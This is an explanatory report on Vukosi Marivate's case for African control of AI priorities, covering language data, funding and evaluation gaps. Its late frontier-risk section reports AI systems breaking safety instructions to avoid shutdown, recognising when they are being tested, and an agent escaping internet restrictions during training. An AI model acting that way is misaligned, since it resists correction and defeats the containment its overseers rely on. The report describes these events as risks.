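# Vukosi Marivate on who sets AI priorities: African languages, AI risk and governance

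## Who Vukosi Marivate is and what he has said in public

Vukosi Marivate is a South African computer scientist and a professor at the University of Pretoria. He works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human speech and writing, and mainly on African languages. For about a decade he has argued publicly that Africans should build, judge and govern AI themselves, because otherwise a few companies and countries will decide what it is for. His argument is about agenda-setting, which means deciding which AI problems get money, research and rules.

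Some of that deciding happens in AI governance, meaning the laws, technical standards, company policies and international bodies through which people try to steer how others build and use AI. In February 2026 Marivate joined the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who assess evidence for governments.

### Career

Marivate grew up in Ga-Rankuwa, a township north of Pretoria. Both his parents are doctors, but his great-grandfather and his grandfather's brother were linguists and authors, according to *Meet Vukosi Marivate* (Maluleke, 2026), a profile by the vice-chancellor of Tshwane University of Technology. He earned two degrees in electrical engineering at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, then completed a doctorate in computer science at Rutgers University in the United States in 2015. His doctoral research was on reinforcement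 learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He began working on language after returning to South Africa, according to Rutgers University.

He has also worked at Google and at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a South African state body. At Pretoria he holds a chair of data science named after the bank Absa. He had held it for six years by December 2024, according to the University of Pretoria's *UP's Prof Vukosi Marivate marks six years as ABSA Chair* (2024), so he was appointed in about 2018. He leads a research group there, Data Science for Social Impact, and is the founding director of AfriDSAI, the African Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence. Its researchers work with communities on African problems, and the University of Pretoria says in *AfriDSAI* that the institute exists because Africa is underrepresented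 in AI. In May 2026 President Cyril Ramaphosa awarded Marivate the National Order of Mapungubwe in Silver for his work on AI and language.

### The Deep Learning Indaba, Masakhane and Lelapa AI

Marivate is better known for three organisations he helped found outside the university. The oldest, the Deep Learning Indaba, is an annual meeting where African students and researchers take tutorials, present research and find collaborators ("indaba" is isiZulu for an important gathering). Its founders were reacting to the absence of African institutions from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, where no paper accepted in 2016 came from a researcher at an African institution, according to Microsoft's *Deep Learning Indaba 2018*. Marivate told Rutgers University that he and his colleagues did not expect government, companies or universities to fill the gap.

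The organizers planned for about 50 people in the first year, but more than 300 came, according to *An Indaba to Advance Data Talent*, an interview with Marivate. The eighth meeting, in Lagos in August 2026, drew more than 1,000. Volunteers have held smaller national versions, called IndabaX, in 47 African countries.

Accounts differ on whether the Indaba began in 2016 or 2017. Marivate's August 2026 essay, *So what else can I tell you about AI?*, dates it to late 2016, when a group of researchers "came together" to start it. Most other accounts give 2017. His co-founder Shakir Mohamed, writing closer to the event, says planning started in February 2017 and the first meeting opened on 10 September (Mohamed, 2017). The group probably formed at the end of 2016, and the Indaba itself probably dates from September 2017.

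Marivate co-founded Masakhane, a research community that grew out of the Indaba. Its members, largely volunteers, build datasets and software for African languages. There are about 2,000 of these languages, and the members set out to change the fact that everyday technology supports very few of them. In *Breaking Down AI's Language Barriers*, Marivate puts the number of contributors at over 3,000. He was one of the project's chief investigators, and the biography printed with his *2026, the year we shine* (2025) describes him as an adviser.

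Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a company that builds speech and translation tools for African languages. It released InkubaLM, which iAfrica describes as "Africa's first multilingual large language model". The company's name comes from the Setswana word for home, and its founders wanted it to be a home for Africa's best AI researchers, according to a podcast description from Nature. Marivate was also its chief technology officer in 2024, when he spoke at Applied ML Days, but his 2026 biographies list him only as a co-founder.

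Marivate has a material interest in much of what he argues for. He asks governments and donors to put more money into African-language data and local research. If they did, Lelapa AI, a company he co-founded, would have a larger market, and AfriDSAI, the institute he directs, would be a likely recipient of the money. Both already have ties to the large technology companies. A 2023 iono.fm interview, *The SA Data Science whizz who wants to solve Africa's 'tough problems'*, introduced Lelapa AI as "a start-up with Big Tech investors". Google gave AfriDSAI $1 million, according to The Citizen's *Google donates $1 million to the University of Pretoria*, and committed $3 million to the Masakhane Research Foundation for tools in more than 40 languages, according to Zawya.

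This second tie is in tension with his public position, since he objects to the concentration of AI in a few firms and one of them, Google, pays for part of his institute's research. Marivate lists Lelapa AI in the byline of his August 2026 essay but does not mention Google's gift there. These ties don't make him wrong, but they are a reason to check his claims about what African-language AI needs, and what it would cost, against evidence from people with less at stake.

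### Language models and low-resource languages

Masakhane's volunteers mostly produce text and recorded speech because of how language models work. A language model is a program that estimates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it by running it over an enormous amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers each time its estimate is off. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are large language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions.

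The method needs so much text because most words are rare and most combinations of words are rarer still. The model can learn what usually surrounds a phrase, and what never does, if the phrase appears in ten thousand different settings in the training text, but it can learn almost nothing if the phrase appears only twice.

Some languages make this harder. In isiZulu, a single word can express a whole English sentence. *Ngiyakuthanda* means "I love you" and combines the speaker, the person loved and the verb. Each such word appears far less often than "love" does in English, so a model learns less from the same amount of text. In a podcast interview, Submedia's *Keeping African Agency in AI* (2025), Marivate named this word structure as one obstacle, along with poor-quality data and the way models encode text.

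Developers take most of their training text from the web, and the web is lopsided. A low-resource language is one with little machine-readable text or speech from which AI can learn. It can still have millions of speakers. Marivate uses Wikipedia to show the scale: about 7 million articles in English, 11,000 in isiZulu and fewer than 1,000 in Sesotho. That is one isiZulu article for every 640 or so in English. Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria, makes up 0.008% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. (The figure comes from a prize citation published with Marivate's 2025 newsletter essay.)

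The kind of text matters as well as the amount. For many languages, the longest text available is a translation of scripture, and Submedia's summary of the podcast mentions the pitfalls of a speech system trained on religious texts. Marivate also said on the podcast that developers cannot "fine-tune" bias out of a large model afterwards (remove it with a short round of extra training). In his view, the languages have to be in the data from the start. If he is right, isiZulu speakers depend on choices developers make long before a product reaches them.

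Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier risk is the severe harm such models might cause if someone misuses them or people lose control of them. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as exclusion, errors, discrimination and fraud. Marivate's own technical work is far from the frontier. In *Breaking Down AI's Language Barriers*, he recommends small models that need few resources and advises against competing with billion-dollar systems.

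### Talks, interviews and essays

Marivate has made his case mostly in talks, podcasts and short essays, and the record is uneven. Broadcasters published descriptions of his 2026 interviews but no transcripts, and the quotations from a Forbes Africa interview come from iAfrica's report of it. *Breaking Down AI's Language Barriers* carries his name but refers to "Professor Marivate" in the third person, so someone else probably drafted at least part of it. His essays, especially the one from August 2026, are the most reliable guide to his views.

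Marivate's early public appearances are about data science. Many from 2020 and 2021 are about COVID-19, for which his group ran a public data dashboard. From 2021 his main subject is African languages. From late 2025 he talks more about who controls AI and who pays for research, though the idea that Africans should shape the technology goes back to the founding of the Indaba. No item below has frontier risk as its stated subject.

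Marivate keeps a dated list of his posts and appearances, *Research @ University of Pretoria*. This report's entries for 2020 to 2022 come from that list unless another source is cited.

- About 2018 (undated): a podcast interview on reinforcement learning and data science for social impact, which TWIML's *Vukosi Marivate* lists.
- 13 August 2019: a lecture at the University of Pretoria explaining AI to a small invited audience. Maluleke, who was there, recalls him urging Africans to spend 1% of their television and music time editing Wikipedia.
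- 14 October 2019: Marivate, in *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona*, an article for the university, asked employers to help pay for staff to attend the Indaba.
- 27 April 2020: a blog post on South Africa's COVID-19 data. In a talk from the same period, which Data Science for Social Impact's *Invited Talks and Presentations* includes, he argued for publishing such data openly by default.
- 9 April 2021: a colloquium for MD4SG, a research network on computing and social good.
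- 1 July 2021: a podcast, *Shaping the future of data science and NLP in Africa*, on working with low-resource languages.
- 16 September 2021: a Business Day TV interview under the title "Talk to the BOT".
- 26 October 2021: an Africa Center event on why African leaders matter to the future of AI.
- 10 November 2021: an article on the COVID-19 dashboard and information in a pandemic.
- 27 July 2022: a public lecture on language technology for African languages, in a series that the University of Pretoria (2022) runs for general audiences.
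- 17 October 2022: a blog post after a US–Africa research meeting.
- 8 January 2023: a podcast conversation, Computing Up's *Vukosi Marivate* (2023), on centralised AI research and what it could learn from more scattered work.
- 2023: the iono.fm interview, after the World Economic Forum chose him as a Young Global Leader.
- 15 September 2023: Marivate (2023), in *One Fifty Four to Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, answered Mohamed's question about what the Indaba should do once its dreams had come true. He wanted it to grow much larger and keep the diversity of 54 countries.
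- October 2023: Marivate (2023), in *To the Future*, a newsletter piece, told African researchers to keep building and to publicise their work.
- April 2024: a TEDxPretoria talk on his route into African-language research, including the Wikipedia edits he made to fill gaps. Marivate posted it on his website.
- About 2024 (undated): the Rutgers University interview, ahead of a summer institute on AI design in Pretoria. Communities without a voice in a technological revolution, he said, find that "everything happens to you, not with you".
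- 17 February 2025: a 20-minute keynote, *Fueling the new agenda for African languages x AI* (2025), at an open science school in Pretoria. He gave a lecture with a similar title at Princeton University, *A New Agenda for African Languages x AI*.
- 2025: a talk at Food Indaba, a meeting on food systems, which Daily Maverick (2025) announced that May.
- 26 August 2025: his inaugural lecture as professor, on language processing as an "adaptive problem". The University of Pretoria's *Beyond the symbols* gives the year as 2024, but Maluleke gives 2025, and in December 2024 the university was still calling him an associate professor.
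- 17 December 2025: Marivate's newsletter essay on the past year in African AI, with a call for more investment from African funders.
- 24 December 2025: the Submedia podcast, on keeping African agency in AI. He noted that South Africa spends about 0.6% of its economic output on research, against an African Union benchmark of 1%.
- 12 March 2026: a television-style interview with Michael Avery, BusinessTech's *Business Talk* (2026), on the UN panel and on adapting language models to South African English.
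- 2026 (undated): a radio interview about the same appointment, METRO FM's *Professor Vusi Marivate*.
- First half of 2026: the Forbes Africa interview. iAfrica quotes him on why Africans need their own capability: otherwise "it is somebody else doing it on your behalf, for their own reasons".
- May 2026: a conversation over coffee with Maluleke, who published it in June. Asked to describe the ideal future of African AI, Marivate declined, saying it would be too advanced for him to imagine.
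- August 2026: Marivate's essay on whose priorities AI serves, which the Süddeutsche Zeitung Dossier also published in a shortened German version.

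## How a few companies and countries come to decide what AI is for

In his August 2026 essay, Marivate asks whose priorities AI amplifies and who gets to shape it. He answers with a chain of claims. He doesn't number them, but they run roughly like this:

1. Technology amplifies what is already there, good and bad. (He takes this idea from Kentaro Toyama's book *Geek Heresy*.)
2. A few countries and companies own the most capable AI.
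3. AI therefore amplifies the priorities of those few.
4. Everyone else hears that building AI is too hard and that they should leave it to the powerful.
5. People who believe this never gain the skills to build, so they can only adopt what others have built.

The editors of the Süddeutsche Zeitung Dossier cut Toyama from the shortened German version, so its readers got the conclusion without the first premise. Marivate's original contains little evidence for any of the five claims. Other sources contain a fair amount, which supports some of the claims much better than others.

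### Technology as an amplifier

If technology is an amplifier, the same AI system should do well where institutions already work and badly where they don't. Some evidence for this comes from the July 2026 report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and it saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat those it flagged. The panel found the same pattern in health care more generally. It also compares the United States, where employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, with Denmark, where researchers found almost no effect on workers. The two countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to prove much.

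Even if Toyama is right, the third claim doesn't follow, because a tool that amplifies people's aims does so for whoever uses it. A nurse in Limpopo who asks an American chatbot about a drug dose is pursuing her own priorities, not the company's. Marivate needs the further premise that owners decide in advance what anyone else can use the tool for.

For language, they largely do. The nurse can't work in Tshivenda if the developer trained the model on almost no Tshivenda. The gap between languages also tends to widen by itself. Jan Buys, a computer scientist at the University of Cape Town, explains in African Business' *Not lost in translation* that the languages dominating the web get better AI tools, so people use those languages more online, which gives developers still more text to train on.

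### Who owns the chips and the models

The second claim is the best supported of the five. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so the two countries produced about 88% of the total. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models.

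The supply chain is even more concentrated. At several stages, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. These companies include ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC, which makes those chips, and NVIDIA, which designs them.

These counts rely on a judgment about which models are "notable", omit secret clusters, and don't measure how many people use each model. Those weaknesses couldn't plausibly turn 88% into a minority. Marivate is a member of the panel, so its report is not fully independent support for him, but the panel took the figures from outside datasets.

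The figures also show that "a few countries and companies" covers two kinds of owner. An African health ministry that wants a chatbot in Sesotho has to persuade a firm, and the firm answers to its investors. Whether the firm is American or Chinese may matter less. Chatham House, writing about the contest between American and Chinese AI, argues that both are foreign technology for many countries. African Business' *Building AI on African terms* (2026) likewise treats dependence on the United States and on China as one worry.

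### Whether owners also set the agenda

Buyers, regulators and open-weight models (models that anyone can download and adapt) could each weaken the link between owning the machines and deciding what they are for.

Buyers have influence in proportion to what they can pay. South Africa has about 14.6 million people who speak isiZulu at home and about 1 million who speak isiNdebele, so a firm that wants revenue has little reason to start with isiNdebele. Pressure can still persuade firms to cover more languages. *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (Cheney, 2025) reports that the Gates Foundation has talked to Microsoft, OpenAI and Google about doing so. In February 2026 Google released WAXAL, an open dataset covering 21 African languages. But Google chose the languages and the release date, and it could decide not to add more.

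Regulators are better at restraining firms than at directing them. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and firms will comply because they want to sell in Europe. Writing a rule that makes a company build a good isiNdebele model is much harder.

Open-weight models weaken the link most. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025), in *Swivuriso*, tested one such model, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, on Setswana and measured a word error rate of 223%. (The rate can exceed 100% because the model adds words that nobody spoke.) After they trained it further on their own recordings, the rate fell to 13% for Setswana, and from 190% to 12% for Xitsonga. OpenAI had not prioritized these languages, but a lab in Pretoria largely made up for that with two NVIDIA chips and a good dataset.

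Several teams have done the same with text. AfroLlama and Lugha-Llama are versions of Meta's Llama models that developers trained further on African languages. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees a "sovereignty advantage" here, because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But it rates outsiders' control over such models as only medium, because they can adapt the model but can't reproduce it. If Meta stopped releasing Llama, the African versions would keep working but slowly go out of date. Open weights also carry a risk that Marivate's essay leaves out, because anyone can train the safeguards out of them and the producer can't see or stop the misuse.

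So the third claim is too strong. The owners decide what a model is good at when it first comes out, and that matters a great deal to people who can only use it as released. It matters less to people with the skill and data to change it, so the argument depends mostly on the fifth claim, about skills.

### Sovereignty as choice

Marivate complains that people treat "sovereignty" as a swear word. "For me, sovereignty means choice," he writes. A society should be able to understand its needs, weigh its options and decide where to build its own capacity and where it "may strategically choose not to". He warns against making purchases out of fear of missing out.

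By Marivate's definition, a country can be sovereign without being self-sufficient. A country that rents an American model is sovereign if it studied the options first, but not if it rented the model because nobody in government could judge the alternatives. Even deciding not to build a model therefore takes local experts, and training them costs money.

Marivate said on the Submedia podcast that South Africa spends about 0.6% of GDP on research, below the African Union's 1% benchmark. He said the figure was about 0.8% before COVID-19 and fell because companies cut back. These are his round numbers, and Submedia's summary gives no official survey as their source. South Africa's economy is worth roughly $400 billion a year, so if he is right, the country spends about $2.4 billion on research and would need another $1.6 billion to reach the benchmark. About half of that gap would be money that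 companies used to spend. He therefore asks both business and government to pay, and objects to multinationals that sell in Africa without doing research there.

The benchmark covers all kinds of research, so a government could meet it and still spend nothing on isiNdebele. Maluleke reports that Marivate has more specific aims: local datasets, algorithms suited to them, and use of the resulting systems in the communities the data came from.

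### What it costs to build a model

Marivate says that Africans "tend to be sold the idea that it is too hard" to build AI, but he doesn't name anyone who sold it to them. The UN panel comes fairly close to that idea when it concludes that developing AI now takes so much data, money, computing power, energy and talent that countries may have to form coalitions to do it.

Whether the idea is true depends on what one is trying to build. Two African language models are examples from the lower end of the cost range. *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from Lelapa AI, and *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a University of Cape Town team trained on all eleven of South Africa's official written languages. The example for the upper end is Llama 3.1, since Meta was unusually open about computing time in its 2024 model card.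 Frontier models in 2026 cost much more. The last column assumes a rental price of $2 per chip per hour and leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts.

| Model | Parameters (internal numbers set in training) | Chip-hours | Rough cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MzansiLM | 125 million | 108 | $200 |
| InkubaLM | 400 million | 3,072 | $6,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 30.8 million | $60 million |

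(The passage with InkubaLM's training time calls the model "13B", apparently by mistake, so its row is a little less certain.)

By this estimate, Meta used about 10,000 times as much computing time as Lelapa AI. South Africa's $2.4 billion research budget could still have covered that one run, so at least one African state could have afforded to train a frontier model once. But a country would also need the chips, engineers and electricity, and would have to pay more for each new run as frontier models advanced. Marivate doesn't propose that African states do this.

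After training on one narrow task, turning structured facts into isiXhosa sentences, the small model MzansiLM scored 20.65 on a scale that measures overlap with human-written text. Aya, a model about 100 times its size, scored 8.9. Without the special training, MzansiLM scored zero on the same task, and it did clearly worse than Aya at writing isiXhosa headlines. African Business therefore goes too far when it presents the first result as a small model outperforming much larger ones on accuracy. Lombard told the magazine that MzansiLM is "not a chatbot" but a foundation for others to adapt.

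InkubaLM's results need similar caution. In one common test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) reports that InkubaLM averages 32.9% across African languages when the instructions are in English. Tonja and colleagues found it comparable to much larger models on this test, but that means little if the larger models also score at chance level. Lombard and colleagues note that many of them do no better than chance on the family of benchmarks that includes this test.

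Small models are therefore cheap enough for any university and useful for narrow jobs, but they don't replace a frontier model. They also show that a lack of computing power isn't always the obstacle. In his essay, Marivate asks how AI can properly serve someone who speaks isiNdebele. After cleaning, the Cape Town team's training text contained 818,549 isiNdebele tokens (words or pieces of words), which is less than one per speaker. Afrikaans and English made up 84% of the training text. When the team capped those two languages to give the others a larger share, the model got worse. Buying more chips would not have solved this, because there was too little text in the other languages.

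### African Next Voices and its funders

African Next Voices is an attempt to create some of the missing material by recording speech. Teams in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages, according to Semafor, and released them for developers to use. The project's leaders, including Marivate, list 17 languages in The Conversation's *African languages for AI* (2025). The Gates Foundation paid for most of the project with a $2.2 million grant, or about $240 per recorded hour, and Meta also contributed.

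Marivate's lab ran the South African part, which has 3,000 hours of speech from 2,353 speakers of isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sesotho, Setswana, Xitsonga, Tshivenda and isiNdebele. Paid volunteers recorded themselves, mostly at home, for about an hour each. Some read sentences aloud from sources such as a farming magazine and goatkeepers' manuals. Others answered open questions, which language teams wrote in each language so that nobody would be responding to translated English. The Kenyan team collected about 3,000 hours from 4,777 speakers of Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali, and built its own open-source recording app because the existing ones didn't suit its needs (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026, *AfriVoices-KE*).

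Africans designed and carried out this work, but it relies largely on foreign technology and money. In South Africa the team sorted its source texts with OpenAI's GPT-4 and tested the recordings on speech models from OpenAI and Meta. The lab also acknowledges gifts from NVIDIA, Google.org and OpenAI. The same few funders pay for much of the wider network. The Gates Foundation committed almost $5 million to the Masakhane Research Foundation in September 2025 (Gates Foundation, *Masakhane Research Foundation*, 2025) and $100,000 to the Deep Learning Indaba a month earlier (Gates Foundation, *Deep Learning Indaba Limited*, 2025). In November 2026 a programme to teach advanced AI, funded by Google.org, began in South Africa with lecturers from five universities (Whitehead, *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*, 2026).

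The choice of topics suggests that funders may influence the agenda. The Kenyan team gave 40% of its dataset to agriculture, and the South African team put agriculture and health among its three main subjects. A Gates Foundation official told Cheney that the foundation's strategy was to collect vocabulary for particular uses, and named HIV, reproductive health and smallholder farming. This overlap doesn't prove influence, because farming and health matter enormously in both countries and researchers there might well have picked them unprompted.

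Marivate has a good reply to the objection about borrowed tools. His idea of sovereignty allows a society to use foreign technology where that makes sense, and nobody can take back a downloaded model or a finished recording. The reply is weaker on donor funding, because donors can decline to pay for the next project. The American aid agency USAID belonged to the same group of AI funders until the US government dismantled it in early 2025.

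African governments could afford to replace the donors, at least for language data. The Gates official estimated that covering about 40 African languages would take $50 million over four years. That is $12.5 million a year, less than 1% of what South Africa alone would need to add to reach the research benchmark. With the price that low, the explanation is that governments haven't made language data a priority, not that it is too hard.

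### Who would hold the control

If African institutions decided what AI is for, speakers of African languages would not automatically benefit. Gagliardone (2024), in *Lock-out, lock-in, and networked sovereignty*, defines AI sovereignty as a state's ability to access and use the data that people produce in its territory. That definition gives sovereignty to the state, regardless of what speakers want. Marivate speaks of what is right for "our people and our societies", but he doesn't say who decides when people and government disagree, and he wants AI grounded in "national institutions". Those institutions have a poor record on African languages. In The Conversation, he and his co-authors blame the shortage of African-language data on decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government.

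Local firms also have their own interests. Lelapa AI's *InkubaLM-0.4B* page lists a non-commercial licence for the model, so another African start-up can study it but can't freely build a product on it.

The South African speech recordings have the opposite problem, because their licence lets anyone use them commercially, including the largest technology companies. The Gates Foundation wanted data that all model builders could use. Uyi Stewart of the organisation Data.org warned Cheney that without trained people in Africa, Big Tech would be the main user and the work could become extractive. Two of Marivate's aims conflict here. If Google trained its next model on the recordings, isiZulu speakers would probably get a better product, but Google would have even more of the market.

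Marivate and colleagues admit that standard open licences do little for local control, and they point to two African alternatives. NOODL sets different terms for users in Africa and other developing countries than for everyone else, while Esethu reinvests licence fees in new data and local jobs. Either would give communities a claim that doesn't depend on a ministry or a start-up. Both are small so far, and the South African speech dataset under the Esethu licence has only nine hours of recordings from eight speakers.

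## Present harms to speakers of African languages and the risks of frontier AI

Marivate wants more African-language data because he thinks people are already worse off without it. In *Breaking Down AI's Language Barriers*, he describes ChatGPT producing "one good, two good, three four" when asked to count to ten in isiZulu. He also mentions a system that translated a remark about the cost of flying into an accusation of cowardice.

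The counting example is probably about three years old. Jade Abbott, a co-founder of Lelapa AI, tried the same test in front of a journalist and called the results "mixed and hilarious", according to NextBillion's *This Company Is Building AI for African Languages* (2023). The mistake is also fairly harmless, since anyone who speaks isiZulu can see the answer is nonsense.

### From missing text to harm

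Translation errors do more damage when nobody involved can spot them. A nurse who uses machine translation to write instructions in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, may not read the language, and her patient may not read English. Neither of them could then check the translation against the original. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites some of the errors that Nigatu and colleagues (2025) documented in such translations. Smallpox became syphilis, gonorrhoea became diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics became intravenous insecticides.

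Partial progress can make this worse. The panel points out that fluent text is easier to produce than accurate text, and that people often take fluency as a sign of accuracy. Broken Tigrinya at least puts readers on guard. Once a model has seen enough Tigrinya to get the grammar right, readers lose that warning, but the medical errors may remain.

In The Conversation, Marivate and his co-authors make a related point about trust. People use language to tell an AI system what they want and to judge whether it understood them. Both are harder for someone who has to work in a second or third language.

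Most of the harms Marivate lists are forms of exclusion. Small business owners can't use a voice assistant in their mother tongue, students can't use AI tools in the language they understand best, and health workers can't get a diagnosis system that can interpret how local patients describe their symptoms. He compares the problem to a "high interest credit card" because he says it costs more to fix the longer people leave it, but he gives no figures. Better English tools do pull users towards English, as Buys argued, but the technical cost of supporting a new language may well be falling, so it isn't clear that the total cost rises.

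A gap in a model's languages also doesn't always affect the public. The panel reports that health workers in Rwanda responded well to a clinical tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda. It also reports that similar support in English improved outcomes in Kenya, where clinicians work in English and can explain the advice to patients in Kiswahili. The people most at risk are those who ask a chatbot directly, without a bilingual professional to help. There may be many of them, since one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness, according to an estimate the panel cites.

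### How large the gap is

In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) set out to decide which African languages researchers should include in safety tests. They first had to find out how well models handle each language. All four authors belong to Masakhane, the community Marivate co-founded.

They first looked at how much text was available. African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a collection of more than 4 billion web documents in languages other than English, while Russian alone makes up about 13%. They then compared the amount of text in 14 African languages with the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Languages with more text generally scored higher. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Fourteen languages is a small sample,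 and the amount of text isn't the only factor. Google's Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic texts about as well as English ones but translated into Amharic much less well, perhaps because of the way models break up its script.

The table gives average scores on AfroBench-Lite, a set of seven tasks in English and the same 14 African languages.

| Model | English | African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
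| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 79.7 | 66.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 81.0 | 67.0 | 14.0 |
| Lugha-Llama 8B | 31.3 | 21.0 | 10.3 |

GPT-4.1's gap averaged 14 points but varied widely by task. The model recognised what a user was asking for almost as well in African languages (84.4) as in English (87.8). On mathematics problems, its score fell from 82.4 in English to 59.9 in African languages, and on translation into African languages it scored only 47.3. A bank's chatbot built on GPT-4.1 could probably tell that a customer writing in Hausa had a question about a loan, but it would be much more likely to get the repayments wrong or explain them badly.

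For some languages the failure is more basic. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o in Oromo, Tigrinya, Bambara, Fon or siSwati, it often failed to reply in the same language and sometimes switched to English, which some speakers of these languages can't read.

The two Gemma models are the best evidence on whether the gap is closing, because they come from the same company and are the same size. The gap shrank by about 10 points between the 2024 and 2025 versions, nearly all of it because scores in African languages improved. But the score for translating into those languages fell from 39.1 to 33.1, so the progress was in understanding and reasoning rather than in writing.

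The UN panel, by contrast, wrote that gaps between dominant and underrepresented languages "persist and are not narrowing", but for this it cites two surveys of bias and a research agenda, none of which is an obvious source for a trend in performance. Azime and colleagues have better evidence for the period they cover. However, their newest model is GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025, and companies have released several generations of stronger models since then. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), which tests four models on 10,000 sentences, also lags behind new releases, discussing Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as current models though both date from 2025. The gap clearly narrowed between 2024 and 2025, but its size at the end of 2026 is much less clear.

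The scores may also be unreliable. On English reading comprehension, GPT-4.1 scored 73.9, while Gemma 2 9B, a far smaller and older model, scored 93.7. That difference is unlikely to reflect ability. The scoring probably marked down correct answers in an unexpected format, and if it did so more in some languages than others, the true gap could be larger or smaller than 14 points.

Even so, these results count against one of Marivate's claims. He writes that major AI models score between 29% and 60% on African-language tasks, without naming a source, and that models with an African focus do significantly better. GPT-4.1 scored above that range. Lugha-Llama, a model adapted for African languages, came last with 21.0, while Gemma 2 9B, a general model of about the same size, scored 39.6. On this evidence, Marivate's claim about African-focused models is wrong as a general statement, though it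 holds for some narrow tasks after extra training, as his own lab showed with Setswana speech recognition.

### What could go wrong at the frontier

People who worry about frontier AI focus on a different kind of harm. The UN panel warns that capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing risk, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It describes how AI could let people with little training carry out cyberattacks, fraud or biological attacks that used to need experts, and how people could lose control of AI systems that act on their own. The panel says that no reliable method exists for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Some systems can also recognise when researchers are testing them, which makes a good test result weaker evidence that a system is safe.

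The second route became more concrete in September 2026, when an AI agent got past OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot service, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

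The agent's access was limited, and reaching a chatbot is far from a catastrophe. But a leading company's containment failed during training, before any customer had used the model, and outsiders could have done little about it. The panel says most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. An African regulator would therefore have depended on OpenAI to notice and report the problem.

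The panel acknowledges that scientists still poorly understand how much AI raises the risk of an intentional pandemic, but the evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger. After Mozilla began using advanced models to look for flaws in its Firefox browser, its security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. An attacker with the same model could find the same flaws. Poorer countries are particularly exposed, since a clinic that updates its computers once a year can be attacked long before it installs the fixes. The panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse for roughly this reason.

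### What Marivate has said about catastrophic risk

Marivate has no well-known public position on human extinction, loss of control or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). *Breaking Down AI's Language Barriers* mentions none of them, and none of his listed talks and interviews has frontier risk as its stated subject. Many of these have no published transcript, so he may well have discussed it somewhere.

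Marivate's published work doesn't show why he is silent about extinction from AI. He has spent his career on language data, and he might think that talk of extinction is a distraction, or that it is important but other people are better placed to work on it.

As a member of the UN panel, Marivate put his name to its July 2026 report, which warns about both language exclusion and catastrophic outcomes. Under the report's disclaimer, members need only agree broadly with the findings, not with each point. His membership is therefore some evidence that he doesn't dismiss catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks a catastrophe is or how much money he would spend on preventing one.

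### The dispute over priorities

Other writers on AI in Africa have been more direct. Global safety work overlooks harms in Africa, according to an essay on existential risk from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and work by Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. Cecil Abungu of the University of Cambridge and his co-authors argue that countries in the Global South need to care about highly capable AI. These positions are compatible, since safety researchers could be neglecting harms in Africa while African governments neglect frontier risk.

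Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, studied what African governments worry about. They read 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union, and rated how much each emphasised development and safety. All fourteen strategies got the top rating for development. Nigeria and Morocco rated high on safety, and six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, rated low. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs.

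One defence of these governments is that a country needs hospitals and electricity before it can attend to AI safety. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while people lack electricity. They reply that many of the risks have already arrived. Their examples, taken from *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), include altered audio clips that helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election and attempts to use AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. They also call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial".

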